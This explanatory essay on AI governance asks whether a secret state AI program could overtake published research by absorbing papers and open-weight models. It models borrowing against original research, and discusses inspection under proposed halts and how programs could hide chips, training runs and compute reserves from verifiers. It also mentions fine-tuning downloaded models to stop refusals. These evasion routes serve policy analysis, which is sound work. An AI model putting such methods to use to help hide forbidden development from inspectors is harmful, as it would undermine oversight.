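# Can a secret AI program get ahead of published research by absorbing it?

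## Secret programs, open research and the two frontiers

A secret AI program is an AI development effort that its sponsors hide from other states or from inspectors, either by concealing its existence or by disguising it as something harmless. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, thought that states probably had no large secret facilities at the time, but that this might change as governments recognized the technology's strategic value. Such programs are discussed mostly in work on international agreements to slow or stop AI development, because the parties to an agreement have to worry that another signatory will continue in secret.

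A secret AI program can use public research while publishing nothing itself. AI researchers post free papers, often with working code, and several companies let anyone download finished models. How far this gets the program depends on what AI progress consists of and which parts of it developers give away.

### What goes into a model

Analysts usually divide the inputs to AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, uses this division to explain that limiting only one input would fail because developers could make up the loss with the other two.

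Compute is calculation done on specialised chips. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run (the process that turns an untrained network into a working model) is the total number of FLOP it uses. Hardware is measured by its speed. One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies use. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and they put the price of sixteen such chips at roughly $500,000 in 2025.

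DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. One H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 128 years to do that much computation. A thousand would need about 47 days, or three months at half their rated speed, which is closer to what developers get in practice. Training a model of this kind from scratch therefore takes either many chips or a long time.

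Algorithms here include all the methods used to make a model: the design of the network, the rule that adjusts it during training, the way engineers split the work over thousands of chips, and the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the operations needed to reach a fixed level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 1,000 H100e today would need about 111 for the same length of time in two years. Some advances were much larger than the average. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 according to the same body of estimates, which equals almost two years of ordinary progress. Google researchers published it in 2017,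 and their competitors built on it.

Data includes the text, code and images that a model learns from. It also includes reinforcement-learning environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks that a model attempts repeatedly. Companies often build or buy these environments and seldom share them.

Few people have the skills to turn the inputs into a working system. Scher roughly estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier development.

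### What developers publish and what they keep

A research paper describes a method and the evidence that it works. A good one lets a competent team rebuild the method and check the result, but it still tends to leave out a lot, such as the exact data, the many small settings the team found by trial and error, and the ideas that failed. Companies that sell access to their models often hold back more, publishing test scores and safety findings but little about how they built the models.

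A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, with hundreds of billions or more in the largest systems. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, usually without its training data or full recipe. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are examples. The download normally includes a licence and the software description needed to run the model. Anyone with the files can run the model on their own machines, where its maker cannot watch them or cut them off, and can train it further, for example to stop it refusing requests.

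People who download a model cannot repeat its original training, because they lack the data and much of the procedure. They also cannot work out how it was trained by studying its weights. Scher and colleagues describe the inner workings of these systems as effectively opaque to human observers, and this is equally true for the company that trained the model.

Published research and downloadable models therefore help a program in different ways. A program that reads about a new training method doesn't have to discover it, but still needs the chips and data to use it. A program that downloads DeepSeek-R1 gets the product of those 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the price of some storage, but learns only part of how to make the next model. Downloadable models may be much more useful to a project short of chips, while papers may matter more to one with plenty of chips and few ideas.

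The open frontier is the best AI performance anyone can reach using published research and downloadable models. The closed frontier is the best that exists, including systems whose weights and methods their developers withhold. Customers can use many closed models over the internet, but the files stay on the company's servers, and companies use some models only internally. The closed frontier is a few months ahead, according to a passing estimate by Scher that the open-source community is "perhaps several months behind".

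What "anyone" can build from published research depends on how much compute they have. A published method may allow a better model than any available for download, but only for those with the compute to train it. Two programs that read the same papers can therefore build models of different quality if one has ten times as many chips. For a small hidden project, the open frontier may in practice be the best model it can download plus whatever improvements it can add with little compute.

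A state might also steal closed weights or methods. Scher doubts that corporate security would hold against a well-resourced government, and he points out that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. Stealing such a secret would move the state toward the closed frontier, regardless of any limit on what it can learn from published work.

### Who might break an agreement

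Scher describes three kinds of violator. The first is a covert state project, which is very good at security, may own secret data centers, and may be completely unknown to inspectors. He compares it to a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The second is an established organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has great technical skill and a known address, and generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or other researcher with few resources, perhaps driven by ideology, who would probably progress slowly without a fundamentally new approach.

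Inspectors can station auditors inside a known company, run automated reviews of its code and require it to keep records. The difficulty with a covert project is finding out that it exists. Scher lists older methods for this: whistleblowers with secure channels and good rewards, conventional intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants and even sting operations. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best.

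A covert state project is the main case in which a secret program might get ahead by absorbing published research. A rogue researcher can read everything a state can, but doesn't have enough chips to build on it. A company under inspection has the chips, but auditors can see how it uses them. A state might have the money and the staff, and be able to hide both. Scher names data centers unknown to the authorities as the hardest problem in verifying limits on research.

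### Two proposed agreements

What a hidden project can borrow also depends on what everyone else is allowed to publish, and here the existing proposals differ sharply.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, monitor large clusters and ban training runs above a set amount of compute. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

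The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues concede that this is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it here. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must be able to find shrinks to a third of its size each year, until ordinary consumer computers become a concern. A leap on the scale of the transformer could arrive with little warning. Somebody might also find an approach outside today's methods that needs far less compute. The coalition would prohibit work that advances general AI capabilities or undermines verification, and keep a list of approved techniques for the medium-sized training runs that remain legal. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative.

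If he is even roughly right, the open frontier would nearly stop moving. It would not go backwards, because nobody can take back papers that people have read or weights that they have copied. A secret program would have the many methods and models released before the halt, but little new material after that.

The other kind of agreement lets frontier development continue at a slower pace and under inspection. The fullest version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario subtitled *Plan A* that the group offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to the scenario, explains how in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary that gives his own opinions. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace nearly all the old ones,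 and move them into data centers that each side can audit. Companies go on training models there, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, and spend roughly a decade using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

In this scenario, companies share their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors and a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", as Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026. This openness is meant to let outsiders check the companies' work. A secret project could also read the research and get a steady supply of new methods. But the weights of the best new models would stay secured, so the project would need its own chips to put those methods to use.

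The plan accepts that some chips will escape the count. According to Alexander, it calculates that a project running on hidden compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems improve AI so fast that the project gains a decisive lead. This is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, also report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects. They add that the people behind the plan put the odds of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for a halt does not exist.

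### Why inspectors care about borrowing

Inspectors under either agreement need some idea of how long a hidden project would take to become dangerous, because that is how long they have to find it. That time depends on where the project starts and how fast it progresses. Borrowing published research improves the project's starting point and takes almost none of its own resources.

Absorbing published research also makes a secret project harder to detect, because reading papers leaves an inspector almost nothing to look for. Data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, Scher observes, and research needs relatively few chips. A project that had to discover everything itself would at least have to recruit scarce specialists, any of whom might talk, and run a long series of experiments. Each published result a project can use reduces the number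 of specialists and experiments it needs, which leaves fewer chances of detection.

Scher expects covert projects to have small secret clusters and to be tempted to do their large training runs on declared machines. One of his proposed checks is therefore for inspectors to review the code of training runs on those machines for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research. This might expose a project that had made its own discoveries, but one that had only copied published methods would have nothing unfamiliar in its code, and inspectors would have to catch it by some other sign, such as the size of the run.

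If copying published research could take a secret program no further than the open frontier, inspectors would have a rough limit on what a program that only copies could do, and they could concentrate on projects that do their own research. That would be reassuring only if a program at the open frontier could not do serious harm. The two questions are therefore whether copying can take a program past the open frontier and whether a program needs to get past it to do serious harm.

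## The argument that borrowing ends at parity

Free-riding means using other people's published work without publishing anything in return. According to one argument, a secret program gains little from free-riding when it matters most, which is when the program tries to get ahead. No author seems to have set out the whole argument in print, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Borrowed work contains only what other people have already found.
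2. So borrowing alone can bring a program to parity with the open frontier, meaning level with it, but no further.
3. Going further takes original research.
4. Borrowing does not help with original research.

If all of this is right, a secret program that wants to get ahead of published research has to do the additional research itself, probably with far fewer people and chips than the open research community has.

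Scher comes closest to stating this argument. He writes that if the leading developers neither publish nor leak their methods, outsiders will have only what they can learn from the open-source community. That is roughly the first half of the argument, but he doesn't draw the comforting conclusion. He expects such secrecy to delay a forbidden project at the start, but says it would give no ongoing assurance that the project hadn't advanced. A project that starts several months behind can still do research.

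The first two premises are nearly true by definition, since a program that uses only papers and downloads can't be beyond the open frontier. But in practice people judge the open frontier by the best released model, and a program could beat that model without any new ideas. It might combine two published methods that nobody had tried together, or train with more chips than any open developer has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if everybody has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences between developers are computing power and data.

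Going beyond parity takes original research, more compute or better data. A hidden program will usually be short of chips. For this reason, according to one contributor to the online discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario relies on larger training runs for progress and holds new algorithms back. Original research is the most likely way for such a program to get ahead, so the argument depends on whether borrowing helps with that research.

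### What growth models say about imitators

Economists have long modelled how countries and firms adopt technology invented elsewhere. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, suggested that education is valuable partly because it helps people judge earlier which new techniques will be profitable, and so adopt them sooner, as better-educated American farmers did.

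Call the level of the frontier T and suppose that it grows at a constant rate g. The imitator's level is A. In the simpler of their two models, the imitator uses whatever the frontier contained some fixed time ago, and follows the same path with a delay. In the other, the imitator's speed depends on how far behind it is:

dA/dt = φ(T − A)

Here φ is the rate at which the imitator closes the gap. Suppose A settles at a constant fraction k of T. A must then grow at the same rate as T, which is g, so the left side equals gkT. The right side equals φ(1 − k)T. Setting them equal gives k = φ/(φ + g), which is less than 1 as long as the frontier is advancing. Better copying raises φ, which narrows the gap but never closes it.

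This formula can be applied to AI with rough numbers. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, which would make g about 1.1 per year. A program that takes four months on average to put a published result to use has a φ of 3 per year, so it settles at about 73 percent of the frontier's efficiency, or between three and four months behind.

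If the frontier stands still, g is zero and the gap shrinks towards zero. The program in this example would close 95 percent of the gap in a year but never get ahead. Nelson and Phelps also found that education is worth more to the imitator the faster the frontier moves, and worth nothing in the long run if the frontier doesn't move. A secret program's skill at absorbing papers should therefore matter a good deal under an agreement that only slows development, and much less some years into a halt.

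This equation states the parity argument precisely but isn't evidence for it. It has no term for the imitator's own research, so the ceiling is assumed. Nelson and Phelps also treat the frontier's growth as set outside the model, and they call their models partial and "excessively simple".

Later economists added the missing term. In *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006) analyse an economy whose firms both adopt technology from the world frontier and innovate. Choosing highly skilled managers and firms matters more for innovation than for adoption, so it matters more as the economy approaches the frontier. Countries far behind can grow by investing heavily through the firms and managers they already have, and closer to the frontier they switch to a strategy based on innovation. In their 2002 working paper of the same title, they add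 that a society that can't switch fails to converge to the frontier. Cerina and Manca, in *Catch me if you learn*, say the common idea in this literature is that different kinds of human capital have different effects depending on how far away the frontier is.

This is probably the best support in economics for the claim that borrowing doesn't help with original research. An organisation can be very good at copying but lack the people and habits it needs to invent. If a ministry staffed a secret laboratory with competent engineers and judged them by how quickly they reproduced foreign papers, the laboratory might catch up with published research but not get ahead of it.

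Adding an own-research term to the equation from 1966 shows how hard it could be to pass the frontier. Let u be the program's own-research rate, meaning the progress it makes by itself each month, measured in months of open-frontier progress. A program with u = 0.5 makes half as much progress alone as the whole open world does. As an illustration, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = φ(T − A) + ugA

A program far behind the frontier advances mostly by copying, but close to the frontier nearly all its progress comes from its own research. The program now settles at a fraction φ/(φ + (1 − u)g) of the frontier. With the same numbers as before and u = 0.5, it ends up a little under two months behind. It draws level only when u reaches 1, which would mean matching everyone else's combined research progress.

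Some imitators may not want to catch up. In *Catch-Up and Fall-Back Through Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2012), every agent can invest in both innovation and copying, and copying is more productive the further behind the agent is. Agents sort themselves into innovators and imitators, and the imitators choose to stay below the frontier because that gives them a better return. A government that only wanted useful AI cheaply might also choose to stay behind, but one that wanted a strategic lead would be willing to pay more than the lead was worth commercially.

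### Knowledge flows one way

The extended equation treats all knowledge as rungs on a single ladder. Each invention moves the program one rung closer to the frontier and leaves it one fewer to copy, so its own discoveries mostly replace things it would soon have read about anyway. If AI research works this way, a small program can't get ahead of a large open community that is still advancing.

But a secret program may also find things that open researchers haven't found. Suppose it discovers a training method that saves 20 percent of the compute, and a university then publishes a different method that also saves 20 percent. If the methods work together, the program can use both and cut its compute by 36 percent, while the university can use only its own. The program gets everything the open world publishes, after a delay, and adds its own findings, which it doesn't share.

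*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry. It concerns how quickly people set new records in fields such as algorithm design, where one series of contests went from full openness to hiding solutions for the first two days. Anyone who can see the leading solution can adopt it and try to improve it one component at a time, while everyone else has to beat a solution they can't see. Open researchers would have the same disadvantage against a secret program's private methods, and they also wouldn't know there was anything to beat. However, openness should also make fields advance faster, because many people refine each disclosed result, so a secret program would need more private research to stay ahead.

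On this view, a program may need original research to get past the open frontier, but what it has borrowed can still help a great deal with that research. Its researchers don't have to spend time on problems that others have solved, and they start from the current state of the art. A team that had to reinvent the transformer before improving on it would take much longer than one that could download the code. Downloaded models may also do some of the research.

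Bostrom argues that if all AI development were closed, each group would have to make every relevant discovery itself, and a large group would be disproportionately more likely than a small one to succeed first. If development is open and the winner is whoever adds "a single final insight to a shared corpus of ideas", a group's chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size. A group with one percent of the researchers would then have about a one percent chance, much more than in a closed world. He draws this conclusion for the case where the hardware is already sufficient and only an algorithm is missing. If hardware is the bottleneck, the group with the most hardware benefits most from openness, and a small secret program gains much less.

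In practice, few programs are also likely to borrow well while doing no research. Firms do original research partly to maintain what economists call absorptive capacity, the skills they need to follow other people's research. Bostrom lists this among the reasons companies would keep inventing even if they had to give everything away. The staff who can get a new training method working from an incomplete paper are mostly people who could also try a variation of their own. So a program that has reached parity will usually be able to do some research of its own, unless its managers forbid it.

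A weaker version of premise 4 is still true. Borrowing gives the program only what open researchers also have, so it brings no advantage over them in making the next discovery. But the program can get ahead of the open world without being better at research, if it accumulates enough private findings to make up for the time it takes to absorb published ones.

### Leads when everyone else publishes

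The parity argument depends heavily on everyone publishing, as formal models of races show. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the paper's illustrative numbers, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing goes to research, they would take 69 months. If every company published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to that same pace without the rule, partly because none of them could get ahead by hurrying.

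Gan calls this an ideal case. Real releases come with a lag, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. A secret program is the extreme exception because it publishes nothing. The companies in Gan's ideal case can't get ahead of one another because each immediately has the others' findings. A program that reads their findings and hides its own can get ahead of all of them, so it has the incentive to hurry that openness removes for the companies.

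How sharing affects the odds of winning a race also depends on whether it helps everyone equally. If all the competitors publish and benefit equally, they all finish sooner, and each one's chance of finishing first can stay the same. A competitor that reads without publishing speeds up only itself, which raises its chance of finishing first and lowers everyone else's.

Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes effort, so its originator can have a period of effective monopoly even when everyone is free to copy it. A secret program is therefore always somewhat behind on other people's published results. But outsiders take longer to catch up with the program's own findings, because they have nothing to copy and have to discover them independently.

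A program can also change its policy on openness midway. Bostrom considers a project that begins openly and closes at the critical time. While it is open, it recruits more easily, since researchers like to publish and build reputations, and it can compare its work with others' work. When it stops publishing, it keeps its staff and what they have learned, and it can go on reading published research.

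### How large a lead could a program build?

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, combines the two effects. Let L be the absorption lag, the time from a result's publication until the program is using it. Let R be the rediscovery time, how long one of the program's findings stays private before open researchers find it independently. The own-research rate u is defined as before.

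Count the open frontier's position in months of progress, so that at month t it stands at t. From published work alone, the program has reached t − L. It also makes u months of progress of its own every month, and each piece of that remains an advantage for R months. Once the program has been running for at least R months, it holds a stock of private findings worth u × R. Its position relative to the open frontier is therefore:

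steady position = u × R − L

If the lag is 4 months and the rediscovery time is 12 months, a program that does a twentieth as much research as the open world (u = 0.05) has private findings worth 0.6 months and ends up 3.4 months behind. With u = 0.5, its findings are worth 6 months and it ends up 2 months ahead. A program breaks even at u = L/R, which is one third in this example.

The table shows how the position changes with the lag and the rediscovery time. Positive numbers are months ahead of the open frontier, and negative numbers are months behind.

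| Own-research rate u | L = 4, R = 12 | L = 4, R = 24 | L = 1, R = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | −3.4 | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | −1.6 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| 0.5 | +2.0 | +8.0 | +5.0 |

A program with u = 0.2 goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead if its findings stay private for twice as long, or if it gets much quicker at using papers. A program with u = 0.05 stays behind in all three cases. Without borrowing, any program with u below 1 would fall further behind every month.

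The leads are modest when measured in compute. At a threefold improvement a year, a secret program's two-month lead means an open developer needs about 20 percent more compute to get the same result. A program 3.4 months behind the open frontier needs about 37 percent more.

The formula slightly undercounts what the program knows. When open researchers rediscover one of the program's findings, the formula stops counting it as private and doesn't count it as borrowed until L months later, even though the program has had it all along. Correcting for this adds u × L, which is 0.2 months when u is 0.05 and 2 months when u is 0.5. The correction lowers the break-even rate from a third to a quarter.

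With an average lag of four months, the extended equation from the growth literature put a program with u = 0.5 nearly two months behind, and this model puts it two months ahead. The results differ because the growth equation treats the program's discoveries as substitutes for published ones, while this model adds them to published ones at full value for a year. Real research is presumably somewhere in between. Many private findings will be a different route to something published soon afterwards, and some will stop helping once the open world moves to a new design. A small secret program could stay ahead of a moving frontier only if a fair share of its discoveries kept their value and added to published work.

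### If the open frontier stops moving

If published research halted completely, the level the program could reach by borrowing would stop rising. The program would absorb the last papers after L months and would then be level with the open frontier. If u is above zero, the program would eventually move ahead of that frontier.

With a low u, this adds up very slowly. At u = 0.05, 24 months of work after the program absorbs the last paper yields 1.2 months of progress, measured at the speed of the open frontier before the halt. That would reduce the compute needed for a given result by about a tenth. The program would need twenty years to gain one year of progress, compared with two years at u = 0.5.

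A halt would probably leave some open research going. If that research falls to 10 percent of its earlier level, the top of the range Scher guessed, and the open frontier slows in proportion, the program's four-month lag amounts to only 0.4 months of progress at the old pace. After two years at u = 0.05, the program is about 0.8 months ahead by the same measure. Rediscovery would also slow. A finding that open researchers would once have made within a year might stay private for a decade if only a tenth as many people were working on such problems and the law discouraged them.

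A halt may also lower u. Many original results combine a new idea with something that another group has just published, and a program cut off from new publications would have to supply both. The easier improvements to the methods it inherited would run out. It also couldn't hire people with recent frontier experience, because nobody would have any. After a few years, these effects could make a u of 0.05 too optimistic for a small group.

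Scher and colleagues imagine that leaders under their proposed halt would have to weigh the danger that a hidden project succeeds against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Those leaders would have to guess u. If they thought it was 0.05, they could wait and keep looking. If they thought it was 0.5, a two-year-old project might already be a year ahead of anything published, and they would be under much more pressure to abandon the agreement.

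### What would break the model

A lead in methods doesn't guarantee a better model. If methods improve threefold a year, a program with a hundredth of an open developer's chips would need a lead of a little over four years to make up the difference. A two-month lead would make up very little of it. The calculation matters most for a program that has a lot of hidden compute, or one that adds its methods to a downloaded model instead of training from scratch.

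The model also compares the program only with the open frontier, leaving out the progress that developers keep to themselves. In its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under the most open of its proposed regimes. The rest includes large datasets, which are harder to leak than a description of a new architecture. Under the tightest security for algorithms, the guess is about 14 percent. To keep pace with all the inspected companies' progress, a secret program would have to supply the missing share itself, which means a u of about 0.33 in the open case and 0.86 in the secure one. The plan's main protection against leaks is to avoid developing new algorithms.

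Open developers might publish less if they knew that somebody was catching up. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper with a formal model of technology races, finds that whether a leader will share technology in return for restraint depends heavily on the gap between the leader and the laggard. Under some conditions, the leader will share only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A known rival could lose access to the leader's work just as it drew close. A secret program avoids this until the leader learns that it exists.

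The assumption most likely to fail is that u stays constant. If better AI speeds up AI research, a program that gets slightly ahead also gets slightly faster. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, warns in a footnote that if capabilities are rising steeply enough, a small initial lead can quickly become an overwhelming one. Under Gan's equations, the companies in the 18-month race take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and 3 to cover the second. The first two months cover about 3 percent of the scale and the last two about 40 percent, so a two-month lead that meant little at the start of such a period could be decisive at the end.

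Borrowing alone can therefore take a program no further than parity. A program skilled enough to reach parity can probably do some original research too, and the published work it has absorbed makes that research easier. The main dispute is over the size of u. Gan assumes, without estimating the relationship, that research speed rises with the square root of research compute. If this also held across projects, all else being equal, a program with one percent of the open world's research compute would have a u of 0.1, and one with a ninth of it would reach the break-even rate of one third. Compute may restrict u less than that, since Barnett (2025) concludes that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

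## Which programs need to hide

If absorbing published research can only bring a program level with the open frontier, and going further takes original research, then which programs need to hide depends on the law. Where the law lets anyone match the open frontier, it is roughly true that only programs doing original research need to hide. A state that wants only what anyone can download has no reason for secrecy there, and inspectors can ignore it. The agreements that most need inspectors, however, are those that forbid training, possessing or using AI at that level. Under them, even a program that only absorbs published research has a reason to hide, and inspectors can't ignore it.

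### What a program can keep secret

A program can hide its existence, its methods, its results or its purpose. The Manhattan Project hid the existence of a town, Los Alamos. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* recounts that the town appeared on no map and that families arrived there under code names. Many AI companies hide their methods, though it is publicly known where they are and roughly what they do. A program hides its results if it builds a model and tells nobody how capable it is. It hides its purpose if it tells inspectors that a data center answers customers' questions and then trains a forbidden model there.

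Inspectors would need different methods to detect a false purpose and a hidden site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three tasks: checking what owners declare, making sure that known data centers have no undeclared uses, and making sure that nobody has hidden data centers. Power meters and devices that intercept the data passing between chips could expose a false purpose, but inspectors can only attach them to chips they have found. To find a hidden site, they would rely more on informants and intelligence agencies. A program that hides its existence therefore avoids much of the technical monitoring, but it has to conceal its building, power supply, purchases and staff.

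### Where matching the frontier is legal

With no agreement in force, a state can match open models by downloading one or by training its own with published methods. Neither breaks any rule, so the state doesn't have to hide the program. It may still hide what the program is for, such as planning military operations, but armed forces also keep secrets about ordinary equipment.

Hardware is a partial exception. According to Baker and colleagues, the United States controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. A state that smuggles chips past those controls has to hide the purchases even if it uses them only to catch up. This affects states that want to train models much more than states that want to run them. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

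A program can also get ahead of published research without hiding its existence, as companies with closed models do. These companies used to disclose more. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training and data in 2020, and Google published detailed research on scaling in 2022, which is why *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes more disclosure as a return to old norms. A company that withholds its methods is usually trying to stop competitors from copying them, but one that had fallen behind might do it to keep customers from learning how much of its product came from published work. Secrecy about methods is therefore weak evidence that a program is ahead, or even trying to be.

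Such a company could keep its methods from competitors and still accept inspection. Baker and colleagues look for checks that would confirm what a company ran on its chips without exposing its models, data or code, though many of the technologies involved don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. If the company refused these checks as well, inspectors would have to consider whether it was hiding its purpose.

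### Matching the frontier under a cap on training

An agreement that limits training changes the position of a state that only wants to keep up. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only the coalition's approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of a model made before the agreement would be banned above a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP.

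The table applies these limits to some existing models. The times extend an estimate by Scher and colleagues for sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their rated speed. Sixteen is the most H100s that anyone could keep outside a declared facility.

| Training run | Operations (FLOP) | Under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small run | up to 10²² | allowed without approval | up to 7 days |
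| Medium run | 10²² to 10²⁴ | needs approval | 7 days to 2 years |
| Further training of an older model | above 10²³ | banned | more than 73 days |
| Repeating DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | banned | 6 years |
| Repeating DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | banned | 8 years |
| Repeating gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | banned | 10 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They set the ban below the state of the art to leave a margin for better methods. People could keep running models that are already public, because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to prevent it.

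A state could therefore download DeepSeek-R1 and use it openly, but it would have to hide the training run if it built its own equivalent. It might want its own because it distrusts a foreign model or because its engineers need the practice. It might also want to train a better model that published methods make possible but nobody has released. That run would have to be hidden too, even though neither model would take the state past the open frontier. The state would probably also have to hide the chips, because finishing in weeks instead of years takes about a thousand H100s, and the draft requires any cluster that large to be in a declared facility.

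Under the draft, the coalition would treat any unauthorised development over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the state intended. The other members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A state could in principle face these responses for reproducing a model that anybody can download.

As methods improve, developers could train gradually more capable models under the cap. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train about fifteen months after the original. A state could then ask for approval to train one openly, provided the methods were on the approved list and the coalition hadn't lowered the cap.

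### Forbidden uses of a downloaded model

A group that downloads a model to plan a cyberattack needs secrecy as much as any program does, even though it isn't trying to overtake anyone. It has to hide its purpose, and perhaps its existence. This is fairly easy, because the download looks like anyone else's and the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

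The draft's training limits wouldn't affect this group unless it trained the model much further. Barnett explains that a regime of this type can let people run existing models because they are not catastrophically dangerous, a category that includes models able to do much of the work of building dangerous successors. Governments would have to rely on ordinary criminal law to deal with lesser harms.

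If a released model turned out to be that dangerous, governments might ban running it or even keeping a copy. A ban on possession would give everyone who kept a copy something to hide, including people with no plans to use it. Barnett thinks nobody could verify that every copy had been deleted. Scher considers restricting AI chips to a list of approved models, but this would work only on monitored chips. He also notes that the nearest precedent, copy protection on digital media and software, has a poor record.

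Running a model takes so few chips that a check on its use has to cover nearly all chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this is difficult because it requires knowing about and monitoring every running copy. Verification is even harder for AI that runs outside data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

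### A state that wants to pull ahead

Secrecy and ambition are most closely linked for a state that wants to pass its rivals and fears they will steal or sabotage its work. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither AI companies nor existing data centers were secure enough to stop other nations from stealing model weights. It also warned that China would probably delay shipments of the parts needed to repair American data centers after an attack. A government that believed this would have good reason to hide where its chips were. It might also hide its results, because a rival would have more reason to attack if it thought the government was about to win.

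This state would also find it hardest to hide. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to conceal and that intelligence services could probably find ones a tenth as large. Barnett adds that rivals might notice if leading researchers disappeared into a government project. The state might have to let others know that the program existed and concentrate on guarding its methods and results. AI Frontiers warns that keeping weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security.

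A state whose AI only matches open models has much less to protect. Rivals gain little by stealing its weights when they can download comparable ones, and they have less reason to attack a program that isn't about to overtake them. So without an agreement, fear of theft and sabotage gives ambitious programs a motive for secrecy that programs that only match open models mostly lack.

### The hidden reserve

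A state might sign a halt and secretly keep a program level with open models so that it could move quickly if the agreement collapsed. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile compute beforehand to keep some unmonitored capability. Such a reserve could consist of chips in storage, copies of the best open models and papers, and a small team of engineers who stay in practice, and it wouldn't need to do any research.

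The reserve is useful only if it stays hidden. If the state declared the chips, inspectors would monitor them, and the state would lose them on leaving the agreement. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which a departing state must hand over its large clusters or permanently disable them. The coalition could also limit how many AI chips its members produce each year, to stop them stockpiling for a quick breakout. Undeclared chips would evade both rules. Keeping a large cluster of them would be a violation even if nobody switched it on.

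How much the state gained would depend on how the agreement ended. If everyone abandoned it at once, the major powers could return their declared chips to training, and a thousand hidden chips would add little. Hidden chips would matter much more if rivals could disable the declared ones. Scher and colleagues suggest an optional addition to their draft in which China and the United States could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. This would give both countries more to lose by leaving the agreement, but also a stronger reason to hide some chips elsewhere.

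A reserve would lose value with age. AI chips typically last only a few years, and under a halt the state would have to replace them from production that inspectors track. The models would become outdated more slowly, because so little new work would be published.

The government might see its reserve as insurance against cheating by others, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from a project to build superintelligence. Barnett points out that rivals need proof that a state has no secret research program, whether or not it has one, and that states may refuse to open classified programs to inspectors. Several governments might therefore keep reserves because each suspected the others, even if none meant to pass the open frontier.

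### What inspectors could find

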